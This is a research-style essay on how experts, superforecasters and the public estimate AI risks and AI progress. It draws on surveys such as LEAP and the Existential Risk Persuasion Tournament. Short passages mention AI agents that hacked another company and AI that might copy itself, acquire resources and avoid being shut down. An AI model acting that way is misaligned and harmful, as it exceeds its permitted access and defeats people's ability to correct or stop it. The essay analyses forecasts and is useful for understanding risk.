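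When AI Impacts asked researchers about their concerns for the next thirty years, they put more familiar harms first, as Americans did in ABC's poll. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Researchers disagreed about slowing down. In the 2024 survey, 34% were most optimistic about a faster pace of development over the next five years, 34% about a slower one and 29% about the current one.

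### Which experts?

Much depends on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe ranging from 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The same survey found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Designers of neural networks are also partly laypeople on questions about jobs and government. Their skill may be of little help in judging whether AI will cause mass unemployment, which depends on wages, demand and how firms reorganise their work, all subjects that economists study. Whether governments will restrain a dangerous system is closer to the work of policy researchers.

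*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies that build the most advanced models. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company staff that it would lead to explosive growth. Company staff may have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but they may also have absorbed their colleagues' expectations.

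Financial interest can push estimates in either direction. A company's employees might play down harms that invite regulation or exaggerate dangers that make their product sound powerful. Pew found that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities. The same concern applies to the interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her, according to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

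The results also depend on who chooses to answer, and most people don't. About 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts emailed in 2024 replied. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered a $50 gift card, but only 120 of the 8,000 researchers they emailed (1.5%) took part. Researchers might reply because AI frightens them or because it excites them, so it is unclear which way this biases the results. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Of Brauner's 119 "experts", 62 described themselves as well-informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

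Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, because people who attend a talk about AI catastrophe are likely to be worried about it already. The two surveys also used slightly different wording and were more than two years apart.

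Some experts have grown more alarmed since the paired studies. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in early October, 30% thought it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small to be strong evidence. Even so, an expert benchmark from 2023 may be out of date, especially since 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within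 five years.

### Why the two groups might differ

The evidence is mixed on the common explanation that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more, but also a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. In their own study, experts were much less worried than the public about self-driving cars but more worried about discrimination, which suggests that familiarity helps people tell dangers apart more than it reassures them.

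Distrust of companies explains little of the 39-point gap between experts and the public in expectations about AI's overall impact. In Pew's surveys, 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%.

Pew found the groups equally close on control, with 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanting more control over how AI is used in their lives. But people can want more control without feeling that they have none, and the German ratings offer some support for control as an explanation. The public saw much more personal risk than experts did in AI that drives cars, flies planes or chooses medical treatments, where people hand over decisions their safety depends on. Familiarity could also explain these cases, because experts may know more about how such systems perform. Control can't explain everything, since the groups saw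 about the same risk in AI that supervises private life, which people would also find hard to control.

People may judge AI partly by what they personally stand to gain or lose, which would help explain the gap. Experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a personal benefit. The two groups disagreed strongly about job loss but hardly at all about false information, which can mislead anyone. Differences among the experts also fit this explanation. 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 36% of female experts, and so large a difference is hard to attribute to knowledge of AI. But self-interest can't fully explain the gap between experts and the public, because both groups were equally concerned about bias, which often harms people less advantaged than the experts.

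Experts and the public may also mean different things by "risk". Brauner's experts rated the personal risk from the destruction of humanity at 31 and from AI that "knows everything about me" at 74. They can't have thought losing their privacy would be worse for them than dying, so they must have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely. The public did the same to a lesser extent, with ratings of 42 and 61. These ratings combine likelihood and severity in unknown proportions. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about likelihood and severity separately and found that experts and the public differed on both, so confusion over the word can't be the main explanation.

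None of the three studies was designed to test these explanations against one another. On present evidence, differences in what people stand to gain or lose explain more than distrust does, and familiarity matters mainly for particular applications.

### Who is in error?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered whether their experts were complacent, perhaps because of an incentive to play down risks they might be causing, or whether voters were alarmist about emotive subjects such as terrorism. They called the answer "indeterminate". Part of the disagreement is about values, on which neither group has special authority. Machine-learning researchers know more than voters about how a model works, but not about how bad it would be to live under constant surveillance.

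Expertise is a better guide to likelihood, though how much better is uncertain. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than other people's. AI researchers have also revised their views a good deal. By the end of 2024, the typical researcher thought machines would probably match humans at every task by 2042, almost twenty years earlier than the typical researcher had estimated in 2016.

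The public worries more about AI than experts do, even though it expects slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Members of the public may be wrong about the speed of progress or the harm it will cause, or they may think that less capable AI can still do a lot of damage.

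The ten-year period in Brauner's scenarios ends in early 2033. By then it should be fairly clear whether cars drive themselves and whether AI makes medical diagnoses. The ratings for the destruction of humanity will be harder to judge, because both the experts' and the public's answers would be consistent with humanity surviving until 2033.

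## How do risk estimates change with the time horizon?

Researchers can test whether the public overestimates near-term AI risks and underestimates long-term ones by using forecasts that give the probability of a defined harm by a specific date, but not by using undated polls of concern. The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions. LEAP's public panel expects less harm from AI than its experts do, which fits poorly with the claim that the public overestimates near-term risks.

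### A serious accident by 2050

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that, before the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

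Experts and superforecasters also estimated when the event would happen if it did. Both groups gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the experts' 62% gives a risk of about 16% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The annual hazard is then roughly 3% until 2031, 5% from 2032 to 2035 and 4% from 2036 to 2050. Experts seem to think that this kind of accident could happen soon and that the danger will last.

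If the public spread its 35% over time in the same way, its estimate for 2031 would be about 9%. To expect more near-term harm than experts do, the typical member of the public would have to assign nearly half of the 35% to the years before 2032. Someone who expects governments to bring AI under control in the 2030s might do that, but that expectation seems unlikely to be typical.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that the public and superforecasters recently underestimated AI progress more than experts did. This is a reason not to assume that the lower estimate is more accurate, although the experts could still be wrong.

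### Catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100

Forecasters in the same survey also estimated the risk of a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and for rapid progress, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median estimates and the annual hazards they imply, counting from mid-2026.

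| Period | Slow: risk by end of period | Slow: annual hazard | Rapid: risk by end of period | Rapid: annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
| 2031–2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 95% through 2050 and 90% through 2100. If the world reaches the end of 2050 safely, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the next fifty years is therefore 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, which corresponds to an annual hazard of 0.11%.

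If progress is rapid, the annual hazard stays level until 2050 and roughly halves afterwards. One explanation is that experts expect the danger to pass once people have adapted. In their written comments, forecasters said fast progress is dangerous because it leaves society little time to adapt, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

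Another possibility is that experts add too little risk for the extra fifty years because 2100 doesn't feel much further away than 2050. The medians are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence for it because people favour round numbers. At a constant hazard, the risk by 2100 would be about 14%. An expert who used only multiples of five would have to choose between 10% and 15%, and a median of 15% would have shown no fall in the hazard.

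The hazard can also fall without either of these. Suppose an expert sees an 87% chance that advanced AI will never cause such a catastrophe, and a 13% chance that it carries a constant hazard of 2% a year. Her risk estimates would be 1.1% by 2030, 5.1% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100, almost exactly the medians. She doesn't expect a dangerous AI to become safer, and she isn't neglecting the distant future. But if fifty years pass without a catastrophe, AI is more likely to have been safe all along, so her average estimate of the annual hazard falls.

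There may be no single line of reasoning behind the three medians, because they need not come from the same person. Here is an example with three imaginary experts.

| | Risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual hazard after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | higher than in 2031–2050 |
| Expert B | 1% | 2% | 10% | higher than in 2031–2050 |
| Expert C | 3% | 6% | 8% | lower than in 2031–2050 |
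| Group median | 1% | 5% | 10% | lower than in 2031–2050 |

The medians match LEAP's and suggest a falling hazard, even though two of the three hypothetical experts expect it to rise. Finding out how many of LEAP's experts expect the hazard to fall would require their individual answers.

A similar pattern appeared in the Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The median AI expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe of the same size at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The implied annual risk falls from about 0.24% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.15% afterwards. Superforecasters gave 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%, which places nearly all the risk after 2030.

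There is less evidence about how the public's own estimates grow with the time horizon. In an online survey of 395 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These medians imply an annual risk of 0.02% for the first 50 years, 0.08% for the next 50 and 0.04% for the remaining 400. People who neglected the long term would not have given these answers, though the survey was not specifically about AI.

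### How likely is rapid progress?

The pace of AI progress matters most for near-term risk estimates. The experts' estimates for 2030 are about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, compared with five times as high for 2050 and 2100. A forecaster's near-term estimate should therefore depend heavily on how likely she thinks rapid progress is. LEAP's first attempt to measure how likely forecasters think rapid progress is went wrong.

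An early version of LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario. In fact, the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, showed how the chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that the panel chooses "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. She would then put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at 36%. Even this figure is a probability, whereas the Institute had asked for a share of panellists. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

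The Institute corrected the report, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). It defended the design by arguing that it can score a prediction about the panel's votes, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. titotal accepted that as a reason to include such questions, but thought the Institute should also have asked directly how likely rapid progress was. The error does not affect the table above, since experts there were told which scenario to assume, but it makes it harder to say which column matters more.

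Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the "slow" scenario is not very slow. By 2030, it has robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. If the objection is right, the slow column is not a lower limit, because progress could be slower still.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates without any assumption about progress: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios, the 2030 estimate would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress and the 2050 estimate a 25% chance, both close to the disputed 23%. But LEAP also has a moderate scenario, and medians can't strictly be averaged in this way, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

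### Sceptics who expect the danger later

Some people who estimate a very low risk for this century estimate a high one for the more distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views worked together. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

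The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next 1,000 years. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the Institute's research director reports that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics 30%. "Bad outcome" was broader than existential catastrophe, since it included AI causing the population to fall by at least half together with a large drop in wellbeing. If we ignore that difference, the annual risk after 2100 works out at about 0.03% for the concerned group and 0.04% for the sceptics, so their disagreement is almost entirely about this century.

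These sceptics hold something like the popular view, in that they think others exaggerate the risk in the coming decades but consider the eventual danger serious. They also gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, almost the same as the concerned group's 88%.

Events before 2030 will probably not settle the argument. Participants looked for short-term developments that would change their minds, but the best one they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. Sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

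### When people expect more capable AI

The public may expect less harm from AI partly because it expects slower progress. In a LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037. The median was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

Yet all three groups made similar forecasts for the immediate future. When the survey began, the longest task that AI could complete at that success rate took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The public's two medians imply that this length would double in about eight months and then take ten years to rise from 3 hours to 8. Such a sudden slowdown is possible, but it would need a reason. While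 the survey was still open, METR, which measures these task lengths, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

This is the clearest sign in LEAP of the error that Amara's law describes. The public seems to follow the current trend for a few months and then greatly underestimate how far it will go. But this is an error about what AI can do, and it means the public underestimates the danger only if more capable AI is more dangerous.

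The public also expects AI to change society less. LEAP measures this on a scale devised by forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. People who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 gave these average levels for 2040.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
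| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Experts and superforecasters responded to nine months of progress by expecting more from AI, but the public hardly changed its view.

Other results complicate the idea that the public expects slow progress. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a 2026 survey by Karger and other researchers, whose participants included 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters. The public and AI experts both gave more weight to rapid progress by 2030 than superforecasters did. A person could think rapid progress fairly likely and still give a late date for AI doing eight-hour software tasks, but the two answers fit together poorly. Many members of the public may have only a vague idea of how AI's performance on software tasks relates to the broad scenarios. If so, their answers to both questions are a weak guide to when they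 expect danger.

### Why experts' near-term estimates differ so much

Other surveys of experts give very different impressions of the next few years. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, experts ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 31st among global risks over two years but 6th over ten, and in the 2026 edition the ranks were 30th and 5th. In *We asked experts about the greatest risks facing the world*, the Forum asks whether the low short-term ranking means that experts are complacent, which is the opposite of the popular worry that people exaggerate the near-term danger.

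The rankings show how experts order the risks but not how large they think each one is, so a risk in 31st place could still be large if the thirty above it were larger. Any danger is greater over ten years than over two, so AI can climb the list only if experts expect its risk to grow faster than the risks it overtakes.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 specialists were far more alarmed about the near term. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their ratings. As of late 2025, they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone, such as deception, cyber-offence and weapons design.

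LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by the end of 2031 at only about 16%. Experts in the Delphi study thought a "catastrophe" was more likely, even though that could mean more than a million deaths. The two groups may really disagree, but much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked.

The Delphi study's definition of "catastrophic" was very broad, and also included more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. These losses could build up gradually, whereas LEAP required an event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that rate, total reported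 losses would pass $100 billion before the end of 2029. AI is responsible for only some of these losses, but they show how ordinary crime could reach the same threshold as a disaster.

The answer format may have raised the estimates further. Experts divided 100% among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone with no idea would put 20% on each. The experts also had to assume organisations and governments would take no additional measures against AI risk. When they instead assumed practical, cost-effective measures, only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

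The Delphi study reports means, while LEAP's headline figures are medians. If nine of ten experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the tenth gives it 91%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10%. The difference matters a good deal for AI because experts disagree so much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

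Who sits on the panels may also affect the estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the Delphi panel included AI risk practitioners, staff of government AI safety institutes, academics and policymakers. People who choose to work on a danger tend to rate it as serious, though they also know it well.

The Delphi researchers warned that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across the 10% line. The 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. The study is better evidence of which dangers experts rank highest than of how likely any given kind of catastrophe is by 2030.

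### Percentages or odds

For very unlikely events, the format in which people must state a probability can affect their answers more than their beliefs about AI do. The 2022 tournament included a separate survey of the public, in which the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Those figures fell between the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%) and the experts' (6% and 3%). The researchers then gave the same members of the public a list of events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

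The public's median estimate of the chance of extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and its median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, as Karger confirms in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The AI estimate became 600,000 times smaller without any new information about AI. It went from about five times the superforecasters' estimate to more than 100,000 times below it.

The lower answers may not be people's true estimates, because the examples could have pulled them too low. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" both times, without having a particular number in mind. The higher answers may be unreliable too, since people may say 2% because it is the smallest percentage that comes to mind. Karger argues that many people don't know the difference between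 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

Experts may be prone to the same problem, although many had considered the question before. By the time of the interview in 2024, the Institute had not repeated the test on experts or superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved short-term questions, so those results don't show which group to believe.

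*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished in 2026, goes further, arguing that these probabilities are guesses without a validated method behind them and that governments cannot use them to justify costly restrictions to the public. The wording effect supports the first claim but does not show that the danger is small. A government that ignored every risk without a validated probability would also be guessing. The essay objects only to existential risk estimates, and one of its authors advises LEAP and considers the project extremely valuable.

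These problems affect LEAP's question about a serious accident less, because the answers range from 35% to 70%, well above the small probabilities that people find hard to tell apart. The difference between the public and the experts is therefore more believable for accidents than for extinction.

### High concern and low estimates

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but the typical member of the public surveyed by LEAP thinks an AI accident that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion probably won't happen by 2050. These views can be consistent, because concern depends on severity as well as likelihood. But someone who sees a high risk of human extinction from AI should also think 50 deaths are likely, unless she expects extinction after 2050.

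The surveys may have reached different people. In LEAP, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, compared with 17% of American adults in Pew's 2024 survey. The answer options may explain part of the gap, but LEAP's public panel could well be more favourable to AI than Americans in general. If so, the 35% figure is too low for the whole population.

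LEAP's survey of risks also came before the alarming news of summer 2026. It closed on 10 June, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The autumn polls that found high concern came after both events. Still, American concern about AI had barely moved since 2023, so it would be surprising if a gap of 27 percentage points with the experts had closed in a few months.

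People may also worry about human extinction from AI mainly when someone brings it up. Rethink Priorities cites earlier surveys in which respondents named, in their own words, three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. Only about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI. A worry that people rarely think of unprompted may have little influence on how they answer a question about infrastructure failures.

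Another explanation is that the public distinguishes less than experts do between moderate and extreme harms. The German ratings of discrimination and human extinction fit this explanation. So do the results of the tournament and LEAP, where the public gave a higher estimate than superforecasters for extinction, at least in percentages, and a lower one for a serious accident. These were different people answering different questions, sometimes years apart. But if the pattern is real, the kind of harm may matter more than the date. People could then overestimate the chance of extinction within a decade while underestimating the chance of a deadly accident in the same period.

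## Have forecasters expected too much or too little of AI?

In recent years forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI, at least on tests of what it can do. Several of the field's founders expected far too much. Neither pattern fits Amara's law well, because some of the recent forecasts that were too low looked less than three years ahead, while some of the founders' forecasts that were too high looked about 20 years ahead. All these forecasts are about AI's progress and use, not harm, but they still matter for judging risk, because someone who misjudges when AI will gain an ability will probably also misjudge when that ability could cause harm.

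### The tournament's first results

The 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts between June and October 2022, when expectations of AI were modest. A year earlier, researchers were elated when an OpenAI model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

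By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
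| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they provide little more evidence than a single result would. If the questions were independent, the four ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

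In an earlier contest, by contrast, AI experts underestimated progress in 2023 even more than professional forecasters did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who ran that contest, had also asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He later reported that they had expected 12.7% on MATH by the following summer, when the best model reached 50.3%.

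The tournament's participants expected too much of some other technologies. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. One likely reason for the contrast with AI is that carbon-capture plants have to be financed and built, whereas a company can raise a test score by training a better model.

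Across all 38 questions, a comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse than superforecasters and experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile. The questions covered energy and weapons as well as AI, so we can't tell from this score whether the public expected too much or too little of AI.

Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, which predict either that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. The questions favoured such rules, because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result fits older evidence. *When Will AI Exceed Human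 Performance?* (2017) cites a long study in which experts predicted political events less accurately than crude extrapolation did, and notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been regular enough to extrapolate.

A recent example is the question of when AI would forecast as well as the best humans. The statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). People who simply extended the trend had long said 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). In July 2026 the Institute concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that these trend-based forecasts had probably been right. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters'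 predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Institute compared new AI systems with an old set of human forecasts, and that superforecasters normally discuss and update their answers. Those are fair complaints about the word "parity", but they do little to support Silver's forecast. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time.

### Forecasts made since 2025

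LEAP's panel has also underestimated AI, sometimes by so much that its forecasts were out of date within weeks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the difficult programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the figure at 53% for the end of 2025.

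The jump to 33% is less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader pointed out beneath the Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one model gets lucky rises with the number of models tested. The previous four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total, so the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. Todd's 53% would mean solving eight of the 15, which would be much harder to explain by luck.

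LEAP's forecasts of how long a software task AI could manage by the end of 2026 also soon looked low. Experts expected the length to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December. By 8 May, less than three weeks after the Institute opened that survey, the Mythos preview had covered 84% of that rise and passed the public's forecast.

Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. In Murphy and colleagues' 2025 survey, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

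Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems, may have been even further off. The median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of that kind until about 2054, and Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. But it is too soon to count the forecasts as resolved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the written proof and the computer code meant to verify it, although Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution.

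People who expected rapid progress have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the end-of-2025 forecasts of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far from typical.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
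| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

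They were close on most of the tests and expected slightly too much on SWE-bench Verified. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, says that three of the project's staff members also expected too much, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench. The project had published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in that scenario. He also thinks the heads of AI companies have been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months has usually taken six to 18 months. He isn't a neutral judge, because he belongs to LEAP's panel and had argued for short timelines since early 2025, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

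The typical expert, superforecaster and member of the public underestimated near-term AI, while the overestimates came mostly from optimists.

### Older predictions that came late

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in *Computation* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

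A group of experts did little better than these individuals. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran one of the first large Delphi studies for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published it as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Their panel on automation made several forecasts that did not come true on time. It expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce by about 1975. It also expected household robots to be in wide use by the late 1980s and a machine to score above 150 on standard intelligence tests by about 1990.

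These forecasts conflict with Amara's law, which holds that people expect too little of a technology in the long run. Simon was forecasting 20 years ahead, and the Delphi panel's later dates were also well over a decade away, but both expected too much of AI.

Promises about driverless cars fit better, because technologists made them and set near dates. In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, three years late and in only part of the Phoenix area. Ford announced in 2016 that it would run a commercial driverless ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it shut down the venture building the technology. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year, but there were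 none. Waymo now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the promises were wrong more about date and scale than about whether the technology could work.

Founders and company heads are not a fair sample of forecasters, because bold predictions attract money and people remember them when they fail. People forget more cautious forecasts, such as a colleague's estimate that the same advance would take 40 years.

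### Does the error depend on how far ahead people look?

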